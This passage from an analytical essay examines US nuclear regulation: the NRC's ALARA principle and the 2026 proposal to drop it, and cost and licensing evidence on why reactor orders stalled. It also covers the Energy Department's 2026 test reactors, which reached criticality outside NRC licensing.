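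That estimate leaves out savings that the NRC could not quantify, and companies that have already built their plants can't recover what they spent on shielding. Devanney also uses "ALARA" to mean a whole attitude to nuclear safety, not just the rule about doses. His complaint therefore seems to be about how the NRC regulates in general, and abolishing the rule would probably do little to address it.

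Regulators around the world have adopted ALARA, yet Cohen wrote in 1990 that nuclear power was the cheapest source of electricity in most countries outside the United States. Devanney mentions three Spanish reactors that normally employ 850 people in total, whereas a typical American plant with one reactor of that size employs 700 or more. Spain also follows ALARA, so the principle can't explain the difference in staffing.

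His most vivid example comes from the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory, where a forklift dribbled slightly radioactive water along a road. Workers dug a trench two feet wide and half a mile long to remove the contaminated surface. The contractor then repaved the road with local material that was naturally more radioactive than what the workers had removed. The example shows how absurd it can be to treat any dose as worth removing, but it is weak evidence of how the NRC treats power companies, because the laboratory belongs to the Energy Department and the NRC does not license it.

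### Making the regulator justify additions

The NRC also has a backfit rule intended to prevent ratcheting. The agency may impose a new requirement on a plant it has already licensed only if the change would substantially increase safety and the increase justifies the cost. It can skip this test if the plant needs the change to be adequately safe or to comply with existing rules. The rule dates from 1970 but had little effect until the NRC strengthened it in the 1980s, so it did not prevent the tightening that Cohen described.

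Since then the NRC has turned down some proposed safety requirements, even after a serious accident. In 2012, the year after the Fukushima disaster in Japan, NRC staff recommended that some older reactors install filters on their emergency vents. The commissioners ordered stronger vents but dropped the plan for filters in 2015 because the expected gain in safety was too small.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not always tighten its standards when it has the chance. It has left its limit on workers' radiation doses at 5 rem a year for 35 years. Around 1990 the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body whose advice most countries follow, cut its recommended limit from 5 rem a year to an average of 2. The NRC kept its limit at 5 when it revised its rules in 1991, and its commissioners declined to prepare a lower one in 2012. In 2016 they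 abandoned a broader attempt to bring the rules closer to the ICRP's advice, after most commenters doubted that the benefits were worth the cost.

The backfit rule makes the NRC justify new requirements but does not make it re-examine existing ones. A company that wants to build a new plant must normally meet all the existing requirements, including any that a later invention has made redundant, like the $10 million device in the earlier example. So the rule only slows the build-up of requirements, and it mostly protects companies that already have a licence.

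### The proposal to drop ALARA

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both ALARA and the linear model, as part of a wider overhaul of the agency. The Energy Department, which has its own radiation rules, dropped ALARA in January 2026 without a direct replacement, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In July the NRC proposed dropping it too.

| | Current rules | Proposed rules |
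|---|---|---|
| Workers' annual limit | 5 rem | 5 rem, but up to 10 in one year if the five-year average stays below 5 |
| Public's annual limit | 100 millirem | 100 millirem, with higher limits possible case by case |
| Doses below the limits | ALARA | A "graded approach", with more precautions as doses rise |
| Annual dose from a plant's releases | 10 millirem | 25 millirem, or up to 100 if the company can justify it on cost |

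Under the graded approach, particular doses would trigger particular precautions. For example, the NRC suggested training for workers who might receive 100 millirem a year and individual monitoring above 500. It kept the linear model as the basis for its limits because it found no alternative with enough scientific support. It also considered requiring few other precautions from companies that kept doses below a fixed limit, but rejected this because nobody has established a dose below which the risk of cancer disappears.

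Supporters mainly want to know what the regulator expects of them. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the industry's main complaint about ALARA is that "reasonable" is subjective. In *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era*, NRC chairman Ho Nieh argues that engineers can design better protection when they know which requirements they must meet. Doug True of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, told McDermott that companies would keep trying to reduce doses and would not let them rise to the limits.

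Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group that often criticizes the nuclear industry, replied that ALARA already allows trade-offs and that the NRC should improve it. Katy Huff, a former assistant secretary for nuclear energy, agreed that the rules needed to be clearer, but she had expected the agency to define "reasonable" rather than abandon the principle. The NRC had considered a clarification and concluded that it would not solve the problem for long. The law already required companies to weigh costs against benefits, and many had spent more than the NRC's figure anyway, so the agency had some reason to doubt that another explanation would help.

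The new thresholds will require judgement too. Nicole Martinez, a health physicist and a member of the ICRP, told Nuclear News that some of the changes might be "just a different type of subjectivity". She thought workers should have individual monitors starting at 100 millirem a year instead of 500, and that the NRC should consider a worker's lifetime dose before allowing more than 5 rem in a year. Amir Bahadori, another health physicist, called the expected savings "quite small" and said they could disappear if workers demanded higher pay for even a slight increase in dose.

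Old requirements are also hard to remove one at a time, since a lax rule may be adequate only because another rule is strict. The NRC had previously declined to adopt the 2 rem limit partly because workers were already receiving less than that, and ALARA was one of the reasons their doses were so low. Kathryn Higley, who leads the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, told McDermott that the United States might need to match the international limit if it gave up ALARA.

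The proposal is a poor example of an agency loosening its standards on its own initiative. The petitions the NRC rejected in 2021 had also asked it to remove ALARA, and some commenters had complained then about excessive costs. The agency replied that ALARA required only reasonable measures. In 2026 it said this was still true but that practice had departed from it. The science had not changed enough in those five years for the NRC to abandon the linear model, but the president had ordered it to reconsider. Nieh told E&E News that the White House was not pressing the agency to take any specific action. However, Nuclear News' *NRC holds public meeting for proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) reports that the agency refused several requests for more time to comment because an extension would have delayed its response to the president's order.

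More than 550 people attended that meeting, on 10 August 2026, and the comment period closed three weeks later. The deadline for final rules under the order was 23 November, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). On 22 October the NRC announced a rule that lets companies reuse test data from government reactor projects. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) calls this the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under the order, which implies that the ALARA change was still pending.

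### Rules that loosened with experience

Outside nuclear power, some safety rules have loosened a great deal without a president having to intervene. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, because they worried that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. Two years later the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's biomedical research, issued guidelines that banned some experiments and required special laboratories for others.

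Researchers then tested the danger. In one experiment, government scientists put the DNA of a virus that causes tumours in mice into bacteria and exposed mice to the bacteria, which were far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed few special precautions.

The NIH could loosen its guidelines more easily than most safety regulators can. It wanted the research to succeed, and it enforced the guidelines mainly by making them a condition of its grants, so it could revise them without changing the law. The scientists whose work was restricted were also well organised, and some of them sat on the committee that advised the agency. In more typical cases, the companies that would gain most from a looser rule may not exist yet to argue for it.

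The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has the usual powers of a safety regulator, but it loosened its restrictions on twin-engine airliners flying over oceans. From 1953 they had to stay within 60 minutes' flying time of a suitable airport, in case one engine failed. Engines became much more reliable, and in 1985 the FAA began to allow 120 minutes for approved aircraft and airlines. It raised the maximum to 180 minutes in 1988 and has since allowed some aircraft more than five hours.

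The FAA tied these extensions to evidence. To qualify for 120 minutes, a type of aircraft could have no more than about one engine shutdown per 20,000 hours of engine operation. For 180 minutes, the limit was about one per 50,000. Airlines also had to meet stricter requirements for maintenance and for planning alternative airports. Manufacturers therefore knew what they had to achieve, and officials who approved a longer route had some protection from blame because they could point to a standard the aircraft had met.

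These two examples were chosen because the rules loosened, so they can't show how often this happens, but they do show that tightening isn't always permanent. Loosening seems easiest when regulators can gather evidence about safety without waiting for a disaster. Engine shutdowns are usually harmless, and airlines fly enough hours to count them, so the FAA could measure reliability without waiting for crashes. Biologists could test altered bacteria on mice. Serious reactor accidents are much too rare to provide similar statistics, and cancers caused by very small doses of radiation are too hard to distinguish from other cancers. A regulator in these fields may never get evidence clear enough to protect an official who wants to relax a rule, even if the rule is too strict.

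## Whether licensing stopped new American reactors

The most serious accusation against American nuclear regulation is that it ended reactor construction. Utilities ordered 251 reactors between 1953 and 1978, then none for about 30 years. More precisely, the accusation is that utilities would have kept ordering many reactors if licensing had stayed as quick and undemanding as it was in the mid-1960s, even though growth in electricity demand slowed, money became harder to raise and many construction projects were badly managed.

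A regulator can stop reactors by refusing applications, by taking so long that utilities give up, or by imposing requirements that make the plants too expensive. Outright refusal is the easiest to rule out. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, reports that no application for a construction permit was rejected and that utilities withdrew the ones that failed. Occasionally a withdrawal amounted to a refusal. Utilities dropped plans for reactors at Bodega Bay in California and Ravenswood in New York City after learning that staff of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, which also promoted nuclear power, were unlikely to support them.

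### Orders collapsed before Three Mile Island

The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), a report from the government's energy statistics agency, gives the history of orders:

| Years | Reactors ordered | Reactors cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1971 | 131 | 0 |
| 1972–73 | 79 | 7 |
| 1974 | 28 | 7 |
| 1975–78 | 13 | 38 |
| 1979–82 | 0 | 48 |

When the accident at Three Mile Island happened in March 1979, utilities had ordered only 13 reactors in more than four years and had cancelled more than 50. *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, published by the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power, argues that the United States stopped building because costs soared after the accident. Rising costs after the accident may explain why utilities abandoned some half-built plants, but not why they had almost stopped ordering new ones four years earlier.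 The accident did make matters worse, because the NRC issued no operating licences for about ten months and then required approved evacuation plans before it would license a plant.

Slow reviews don't explain the timing of the drop in reactor orders much better. Linda Cohen, in *Innovation and Atomic Energy* (1979), found that construction permits took an average of 13 months for applications made in 1966 and 37.7 months for those made in 1970. Part of the increase came from a 1971 court ruling about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, which made the AEC write its own environmental impact statements and halted licensing for 18 months. Yet utilities ordered 38 reactors in 1972 and a record 41 in 1973, when the industry knew how slow licensing had become.

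Growth in electricity demand then slowed. The oil embargo of late 1973 raised fuel costs, which pushed up the price of electricity and slowed the economy. Before the embargo, utilities had expected peak demand to grow by about 7 percent a year, which would double it in ten years. By 1981 they expected between 1.8 and 4.2 percent, depending on the region. At 3 percent, demand grows by only 34 percent in ten years, so a utility needs about a third as much new capacity as it would at 7 percent. A reactor ordered in 1973 to meet demand that never appeared was a bad investment, however quickly the AEC licensed it.

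### The reasons utilities gave

The Energy Information Administration examined all 100 cancellations. It used state utility commission decisions for most of the expensive ones and asked the utilities about the rest. Lower demand forecasts contributed to about half. Trouble raising money contributed to 44 and was the only reason for five. Changing regulations, licensing delays and uncertainty about future standards contributed to 37, but were never the only reason. In 18 cases another source of power had become cheaper, and in six a state had refused permission.

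Utilities had some reason to slant these answers. A commission would normally let a utility recover the cost of an abandoned plant from its customers only if the utility had spent the money prudently, so blaming the economy or the NRC was safer than blaming its own managers. But other inquiries produced similar lists. GAO's *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), which covered power plants of all kinds, put slower demand first, financing second and a slow, uncoordinated regulatory system third. *Study of factors governing US utility nuclear power decisions* drew on senior managers at utilities with two-thirds of the country's planned and existing nuclear capacity. It listed delay in licensing and construction as one of four triggers, along with finance, demand and hostile state governments.

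The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, could borrow easily, but it had cut its demand forecasts so far that it still could not justify finishing at least four of its reactors.

Regulation also contributed to the financing trouble, but usually through the state commissions that controlled electricity prices rather than through reactor licensing. When commissions held prices down while costs rose, utilities earned too little to pay for new plants, and their share prices fell so low that selling more shares hurt existing investors. Private utilities raised 30 percent of their new capital from outside investors in the early 1960s, but needed to raise more than half that way by about 1980.

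Between 1972 and 1982, utilities cancelled about 110,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity but only about 23,000 megawatts of coal, oil and gas capacity. Slower demand alone would probably have led to more even cuts. The Energy Information Administration thought reactors were more vulnerable to cancellation because they took longer to build, cost more and had less predictable costs. Licensing contributed to all three, so it probably influenced some of the 63 cancellations for which nobody mentioned it.

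### Where the delays came from

Supporters of nuclear power often accused its opponents of using public hearings to delay permits. Linda Cohen tested this with the records of 116 reactors whose owners applied between 1966 and 1974. One group raised 223 issues against the McGuire plant in North Carolina, and the licensing board admitted about a dozen. According to Benson's summary of her results, boards rejected or set aside 89 of 103 substantive objections and upheld only four of major importance.

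Hearings that dealt with accident risk took about 11 months longer than others that began in the same year, while procedural objections made no measurable difference. Linda Cohen concluded that the delays came mainly from the regulator's own uncertainty about whether reactors were safe. One staff member told her that the staff knew more about what could go wrong, "so we have more things to look at".

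Permit delays added modestly to the cost of building a reactor. Estimates at the time were that each month's delay in a construction permit added between a third and two-thirds of one percent to the cost of construction. The rise in permit time from 13 months to 37.7 would therefore have added about 8 to 16 percent, while the real cost of a reactor more than quadrupled over roughly the same period.

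Her findings on innovation are less favourable to the regulator. The AEC let utilities start building before they had finished the design so that they could adopt improvements along the way, but this also exposed them to years of further changes. The regulator required design changes in every application it approved up to 1978. Utilities responded by seeking permits for several identical reactors at once, even if they did not plan to finish the last for many years, because reviewing four took little longer than reviewing one. They also had good reason to avoid unusual designs. The only very different commercial reactor of the period, a gas-cooled plant at Fort St. Vrain in Colorado, took 23 months to get its permit, compared with an average of 13, though a single plant can't prove much.

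### What made reactors so expensive

If licensing stopped new reactors, it probably did so by making them too expensive. The Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (1986) examined plants begun between 1966 and 1977. The table gives some of its figures for overnight cost, in 1982 dollars per kilowatt of capacity. Overnight cost is what a plant would cost if its owners could build it instantly and pay no interest.

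| Construction began | Cost expected at the start | Actual cost | Months expected | Actual months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | $298 | $623 | 52 | 91 |
| 1970–71 | $404 | $1,407 | 59 | 132 |
| 1974–75 | $615 | $2,346 | 68 | 132 |

With interest included, the cost rose from about $700 to $3,100. Three-quarters of the increase came from using more labour, materials and equipment, so most of it would have occurred even if borrowing had been free. Real interest rates were negative for five of the years between 1971 and 1981. High rates did serious damage only after 1981, to plants that utilities had already begun.

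The table also helps explain why utilities kept ordering until 1974. They expected to pay about a quarter of what the last plants eventually cost. Stricter requirements may therefore have discouraged orders only some years later, when utilities saw the actual costs.

The agency found that overnight costs rose by about 9 percent for each year later that construction started, after adjusting for the plant's size, how long it took to build and several other differences. It interpreted this as the combined effect of stricter rules and growing experience. A plant that took 1 percent longer to build also cost about 1.2 percent more, but delay may not have been the cause. A long project gives the regulator more time to change the rules, but bad management could also make a project both longer and more expensive, and the agency could not separate the two explanations.

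It did find one large difference that federal safety rules are unlikely to explain. Utilities that managed construction themselves built plants for about 35 percent less than those that hired an outside firm, although they all had the same regulator. As the self-managing utilities gained experience, their costs also fell relative to the others'. More experienced outside contractors were no cheaper.

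Charles Komanoff's *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981) offers a more sympathetic account of why the rules tightened. If each reactor has the same chance of an accident, ten times as many reactors will have ten times as many accidents. A regulator that wants to keep the total constant must make each reactor safer as the number grows. This is a sensible reason to tighten rules without new evidence of danger, but it doesn't show that the total should stay constant, since more reactors also produce more benefits.

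In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) tried to identify the causes of overruns by breaking a plant's cost into its parts. They first checked whether repeating a design made it cheaper. For all four standard American designs with enough plants to compare, costs rose as utilities built more of them, and for three of the designs the first plant was the cheapest.

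They then divided the cost of one Westinghouse design into 61 items. Between 1976 and 1987, 72 percent of the cost increase came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. The people who compiled the underlying data blamed the spread of safety rules, repeated redesign and rework to satisfy them, managers' preoccupation with inspections, and the low morale that resulted. Their explanation supports the case against regulation, but they did not quantify these causes.

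Eash-Gates and her co-authors modelled the cost of the containment building, the steel and concrete structure that keeps radioactive material in after an accident. The cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30 percent of the increase to safety staff interfering with work on site, and the rest to design changes and to workers becoming less productive for other reasons. In one survey of six plants, skilled workers were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, often because they lacked tools or materials or because another crew was in the way.

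The 30 percent applies only to the building, which accounts for 3 to 4 percent of a plant's cost, and the researchers had to use their judgement in assigning causes. They counted some of the effect of the NRC's more detailed quality standards under research and development. The newer design also had a much thicker steel shell because Westinghouse wanted the plant to cool itself without operators or pumps, which is partly a safety measure. A broader definition of regulation would give a higher figure. Even the libertarian Cato Institute accepts that the effect of rules is difficult to separate from that of bad management and design.

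### Cheaper reactors in other countries

If American regulation was unusually harmful, reactors should have done better elsewhere. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus collected the overnight costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all reactors ever built. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, which summarises their 2016 paper, the United States was an outlier. Costs rose much more slowly in several other countries and fell continuously in South Korea. The three researchers concluded that nuclear power does not inherently become more expensive.

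Critics thought the data showed nearly the reverse. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, pointed out that South Korea was the only one of the seven countries studied where costs had clearly fallen in the modern era, and that the Korean figures came from the country's nuclear utility and had not been independently audited. The French figures left out €10 billion of engineering and start-up costs. Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues, in *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, noticed that the original paper listed 24, 25, 26 and 28 Korean reactors in different places, so it may have included estimates for unfinished plants. In their own data on 180 reactors in seven countries, more than 97 percent went over budget.

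Both groups also objected to leaving out interest, which made up 46 percent of the upfront cost of an average American reactor. A slow regulator does much of its damage by increasing interest, so overnight costs, which exclude it, would understate the harm even if licensing were entirely to blame.

The critics are right that the paper does not show that reactors stay cheap under good conditions. But the American cost increase was unusually steep, and South Korea is still the best candidate for a country that avoided one. The two countries differed in much more than regulation. One state-owned company designs, builds and runs all of South Korea's reactors. It first imported mature foreign designs, then built versions of them one after another. The 110 American plants with operating licences at the end of 1988 belonged to 64 utilities, according to GAO, and many of those utilities never built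 more than one or two. South Korea's regulator may also have missed problems that a stricter one would have caught. In 2012 and 2013 the country had to shut several reactors after investigators found that suppliers had forged safety certificates for reactor parts.

France similarly had one utility, one main reactor supplier and long runs of nearly identical plants, and its costs rose far less than America's. But the same utility began a single reactor of a new design at Flamanville in 2007 and finished it 12 years late, at about four times the original budget. French safety rules had become stricter by then, and the industry had gone years without starting a reactor. Neither country's record isolates the effect of regulation, because several things changed at once in both.

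Construction times varied widely among American plants under the same regulatory system. St. Lucie 2 in Florida took six years to build, even though the Three Mile Island accident happened midway through. Other plants under construction at the time took more than twice as long. A competent builder could evidently finish a reactor at a tolerable cost under the NRC's rules, though it may have needed some luck in which rules changed and when.

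### Vogtle and NuScale

In the 1990s and 2000s the government tried to fix the licensing process with a new procedure. The NRC can now approve a design in advance and then issue one licence to build and operate a plant, so that a utility doesn't spend billions before learning whether it may run the reactor. Between 2012 and 2018 the agency issued such licences for 14 large reactors, and utilities have finished two of them.

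The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied to build two new reactors in March 2008 and got their licence in February 2012. They expected to have both running by 2017 for about $14 billion, but the first entered service in July 2023 and the second in April 2024, at a total cost of roughly $35 billion. Licensing took almost four of the 15 years between the application and the first reactor's start. Construction took most of the rest. It began with an incomplete design and relied on factory-made sections that often arrived late or defective. Westinghouse, the designer, went bankrupt in 2017. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that concrete work at Vogtle and at the Summer plant in South Carolina, which used the same design, went eight to 13 times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed. The owners of Summer gave up in 2017 after spending $9 billion.

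Regulation had some part in this. A new rule on aircraft impacts made Westinghouse redesign the building around the reactor, and the builders needed the NRC's permission for significant departures from the approved design. A rule that fixes the design before construction works badly when the design isn't really finished. But the owners of most of the other licensed reactors never started building them, mainly because natural gas had become cheap and demand for electricity had stopped growing.

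NuScale, an Oregon company that designs small reactors, is a better case for the critics. It applied for approval of its first design at the end of 2016. NRC staff finished their safety review in 2020, and the certification took effect in early 2023. NuScale said the application took more than $500 million and two million hours of work to prepare. An established manufacturer might absorb that expense, but a start-up has to raise the money years before it can sell anything. As with Huber's imaginary pesticide, some companies with good designs presumably never apply, and nobody knows how many.

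NuScale got its approval but then lost its first customer. A group of small utilities in Utah and neighbouring states had planned to build six of its reactors in Idaho. In January 2023 the expected price of the power rose from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour, even after a large federal subsidy. NuScale and the utilities blamed higher interest rates and the price of materials such as steel. Too few towns signed up to buy the electricity, and the partners cancelled the project that November. Some licensing work remained, because they had switched to a more powerful version of the reactor that the NRC did not approve until 2025. But the estimated cost of the plant had reached $9.3 billion, and the $500 million spent on the first application would be about 5 percent of that even if this project paid all of it.

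### What the extra scrutiny bought

Benson calls the old alliance of utilities, the AEC and a friendly congressional committee the "uranium triangle". It broke up in the 1970s as environmental groups and state governments joined the licensing process, Congress split the AEC, and the committee lost its powers. Reviews for operating licences averaged 21 months before the Calvert Cliffs ruling and 82 months for applications made after it. The stricter process might still have been justified if it made reactors safer.

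Benson compared these review times with the number of safety incidents that each plant later had to report to the NRC from 1984 to 2020. A 1 percent longer review was associated with about 0.4 percent fewer incidents. If the relationship were causal, the increase from 21 to 82 months would have cut incidents by 42 percent. The association remained when he compared plants of the same age or design, and when he accounted for construction costs.

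There are good reasons to doubt that longer reviews caused the improvement, as Benson says. Reviews for operating licences ran alongside construction, so a long review may just reflect slow construction, and slower builders might have been more careful. Longer reviews of construction permits, more objections from state governments and more amendments to a plant's safety documents had no apparent effect on incidents. Most incidents were also minor, and a plant with fewer of them isn't necessarily less likely to melt down.

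This has to be weighed against the harm from whatever produced the electricity instead. In *Electricity generation and health* (2007), Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated that air pollution from European coal plants causes about 24.5 deaths per billion kilowatt-hours, compared with 2.8 for gas and far less than one for nuclear power. At those rates, replacing the 7.9 billion kilowatt-hours a one-gigawatt reactor produces each year with coal power would kill roughly 190 people a year, and replacing them with gas power would kill about 22.

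If a meltdown would kill 10,000 people, well above most estimates for Fukushima or Three Mile Island, a year's delay that led to more coal burning would save lives overall only if it cut the plant's lifetime risk of a meltdown by about 2 percentage points. But power reactors worldwide have had about five serious meltdowns in some 20,000 years of operation, or about a 1 percent risk over a 40-year life. On these numbers, even a delay that eliminated the risk would cause more deaths than it prevented.

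The calculation leaves out an accident's other costs, which can be much larger than the deaths suggest. Gilbert and colleagues cite an estimate of $166 billion for Fukushima. The calculation also applies only to delays that caused more coal burning. A reactor that a utility cancelled because nobody needed the power would not have replaced much coal. However, the Energy Information Administration believed that many of the cancelled plants could have displaced oil and gas.

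Larger estimates deserve more suspicion. In a 2017 paper, Peter Lang calculated that nuclear power could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths worldwide if the early trends in cost and construction had continued. Those trends would have made reactors about 90 percent cheaper than they are. But manufacturers sold some of the early American plants at a loss, so the early prices were a poor guide to later costs.

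### How much of the stall licensing explains

Waiting for permits explains very little, since it added perhaps 8 to 16 percent to a cost that more than quadrupled. Safety requirements explain much more. The Energy Information Administration associated stricter rules with an increase of 9 percent a year, which would double the overnight cost in the eight years between the first and last rows of the table. The actual cost rose to 3.8 times its starting level, or almost two doublings, so regulation might account for about one of them. This estimate could be too high, because anything else that got steadily worse over those years would look the same in the data. It could also be too low, because it excludes rules that changed during construction and because growing experience should have made plants cheaper.

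Higher costs were only one reason utilities stopped ordering reactors. Utilities ordered a record number when reviews were already slow, stopped when electricity demand fell, and never named regulation as the sole reason for a cancellation. A reasonable guess is that licensing and safety rules together account for about a third of the stall up to the early 1980s. Nobody has measured this, and someone who thinks cheaper reactors would have displaced many coal plants could defend an estimate of half. The claim that licensing was the whole cause is much harder to defend, and so is even the claim that many utilities would have bought a reactor at half the price in 1982, when they were cancelling coal plants as well.

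## How firms and governments go around a slow regulator

In the early 1980s utilities had little reason to bypass the NRC, because few still wanted a reactor. By 2025 technology companies needed electricity for data centres, investors had put billions of dollars into start-ups designing small reactors, and President Trump wanted some of those reactors running by a set date. Fifteen months after his order, five had started up without an NRC licence.

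Circumvention can take several routes, which differ mainly in how much protection they leave in place.

| Route | Who acts | What they need | Safety oversight that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival authority | A president or minister, with willing companies | A second agency with overlapping legal powers | The second agency's review |
| Court challenge to jurisdiction | Companies, patients or states | A plausible reading of the law | Other laws that still apply |
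| Statutory exemption | A legislature | Enough votes | Any conditions in the exemption |
| Move abroad | Companies | A host country and customers there | The host country's regulator |
| Illegal supply | Users and suppliers | A source, and police who look away | Only the suppliers' own checks |

Some of these workarounds are less effective than they sound. A lawsuit helps only if it succeeds or frightens the regulator into a concession. A company that moves abroad usually has to satisfy a different regulator there. For example, Last Energy, an American start-up, still needs a licence from the British regulator for the reactors it plans to build in Wales.

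### The Energy Department's reactors

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires any "person" who operates a reactor to have a licence, but its definition of a person excludes the Energy Department and its contractors (Ponangi and Lutz, 2025). The department has therefore approved its own reactors, usually a handful on government land for research or weapons work. Since 1974, however, the NRC has had to license some of the department's reactors if they are meant to show that a design is suitable for commercial use.

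Trump dealt with that limit in *Executive Order 14301*, signed in May 2025. He declared that a reactor under the Department of Energy's control that sells no electricity is for research, which gives the department jurisdiction over it. He told the Secretary of Energy to approve at least three reactors outside the national laboratories, with the goal of bringing them to criticality by 4 July 2026. Companies had to pay for everything from design to decommissioning, except the department's reviews, which the department paid for itself. The NRC charges applicants by the hour for its reviews.

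Power Magazine's *DOE Pilot Program Targets Three Nuclear Test Reactors for 2026 Criticality* says the programme exploits a regulatory grey area. A month before the order, the Idaho National Laboratory had warned Congress that the boundary between the Department of Energy's authority and the NRC's was unclear, and recommended changing the law. In *Energy Department Announces New Pathway to Test Advanced Reactors*, the department wrote that the programme was not meant to demonstrate commercial suitability, but also that it would give companies a fast track to commercial licences.

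| Company and reactor | First critical in 2026 | Site |
|---|---|---|
| Antares, Mark-0 | 4 June | Idaho National Laboratory |
| Valar Atomics, Ward 250 | 22 June | San Rafael Energy Lab, Utah |
| Deployable Energy, Unity | 30 June | Idaho National Laboratory |
| Aalo Atomics, Aalo-X | 4 July | Idaho National Laboratory |
| Oklo, Groves | 5 August | Private land in Lockhart, Texas |

Trump had asked for three reactors outside the national laboratories by 4 July, and only Valar's was outside them by then. Strictly, the goal was missed, although the Department of Energy (2026) announced that it had beaten it by one reactor. Deployable's reactor came through a programme created after the pilot, the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad. The department set this up because other companies also wanted to test designs outside the usual NRC process, according to Nuclear News' *Deployable Energy achieves criticality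 at INL* (2026). Deployable was still fast, taking about 150 days from the start of its project to criticality. The Idaho laboratory had not started up a novel reactor design in more than 50 years.

### What zero-power criticality shows

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. A reactor is critical when each fission causes, on average, exactly one more, so the chain reaction continues at a steady rate. That rate can be very high or close to zero. Mark-0 reached zero-power criticality, meaning it sustained the reaction with "essentially no measurable energy output", according to the Idaho laboratory's director, John Wagner, in Power Magazine's *Antares Mark-0 Becomes First Advanced Nuclear Reactor to Achieve Criticality*.

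Such a test checks the arrangement of the fuel, the calculations of how neutrons behave in the core, and the controls that start and stop the reaction. It also shows that a company can obtain fuel, build a core and train people to run it.

The test reveals very little about heat, which causes the worst accidents. After a reactor shuts down, the radioactive products of fission keep decaying, and at first they give off about 6 or 7 percent of the heat the reactor was producing, or about 65 kilowatts for a reactor that was running at 1 megawatt. This heat melted fuel at Three Mile Island and Fukushima after cooling failed. A reactor that has run only at a watt or so produces almost none, so it can't show whether the cooling would work, and Mark-0 had no heat-removal system.

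The Department of Energy (2026) nevertheless announced that the Antares test "confirms that the reactor can operate safely". That may be true of Mark-0 at zero power, but it is not yet true of Mark-1, which Antares plans to run at full power and use to make electricity in 2027.

Supporters have a better argument than the one in the department's press release. Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors* points out that American companies had largely stopped building prototypes, so the first real test of a design was often the first commercial plant. Problems appeared when they were most expensive to fix, as they did at Vogtle. Companies can find some of these problems earlier by building a small prototype.

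This is a good reason to build prototypes, but it doesn't show that anyone had to avoid the NRC to build them, because the NRC also licenses test reactors. In December 2023, it gave Kairos, a reactor company, a construction permit for a test reactor called Hermes, a little over two years after Kairos applied. A start-up could reasonably prefer the department's timetable, but a two-year wait is far from blanket obstruction.

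### How the department's review differs from the NRC's

On paper, the Department of Energy's safety review resembles NRC licensing. A company agrees with the department on how it will analyse safety, submits a preliminary analysis and then a final one, and goes through a readiness review before start-up. World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* notes that this process mirrors many elements of NRC licensing, and the department calls the two "fundamentally similar".

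The Department of Energy can change its safety rules more easily than the NRC can. The NRC normally needs a rulemaking to change its regulations, but many of the department's requirements are in internal orders that officials can rewrite on their own. Brumfiel (2026) reported in *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* that officials did this in 2025 and gave the new orders to companies without publishing them. The rewrite removed more than 750 pages, about two-thirds of the total. Seven security directives totaling over 500 pages became one 23-page order. Officials dropped ALARA and the requirement that a named engineer take responsibility for each critical safety system. They also replaced a ban on most radioactive discharges into public sewers with a statement that companies should avoid them. The department published the orders about a month after journalists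 revealed that they existed.

The department is also less independent than the NRC. Each company gets a "concierge team" to speed up its application, and the team reports directly to the energy secretary, who had to meet the president's deadline. Congress split up the AEC in 1974 to separate promoting nuclear power from regulating it, and the programme partly reunites the two. About 30 of the department's experts and a dozen borrowed from the NRC were reviewing 11 designs, or roughly four people per design. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the department asked universities for volunteers to help.

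In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives* (2026), Edwin Lyman called the programme a way to get around the NRC's more rigorous rules on a "legally dubious" basis. Christopher Hanson, a former NRC chairman whom Trump fired in 2025, doubted that shorter rules would save time, because the detailed ones had told companies how to comply. Tison Campbell, a former NRC lawyer, worried that companies following the new orders might break laws that still applied, such as the Clean Water Act. Katy Huff, the former assistant secretary, wanted the department to discuss the looser rules in public.

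The number of pages removed is a poor measure of danger. A reactor that never produces measurable heat builds up very few fission products, and many rules written for larger reactors may be excessive for it. But the department rewrote its orders for the whole programme, including reactors meant to run at full power. Several designs also use uranium enriched well beyond ordinary reactor fuel. A thief could take that fuel whether or not the reactor had ever run, so low power is no reason to relax security.

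### What happened to the NRC

A company that wants to sell electricity from one of these reactors still needs an NRC licence. *NRC lawsuit could hand states power over advanced reactors* (Camacho, 2025) reports that the administration told the NRC in 2025 to expect to give "rubber stamp" approval to reactors that the Energy or Defense Departments had already tested. But *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* explains that under the NRC's October 2026 rule on reusing those departments' test data, applicants must still meet all of the NRC's requirements. They must also identify any differences in design, site or hazards between the test reactor and the commercial one that could affect safety.

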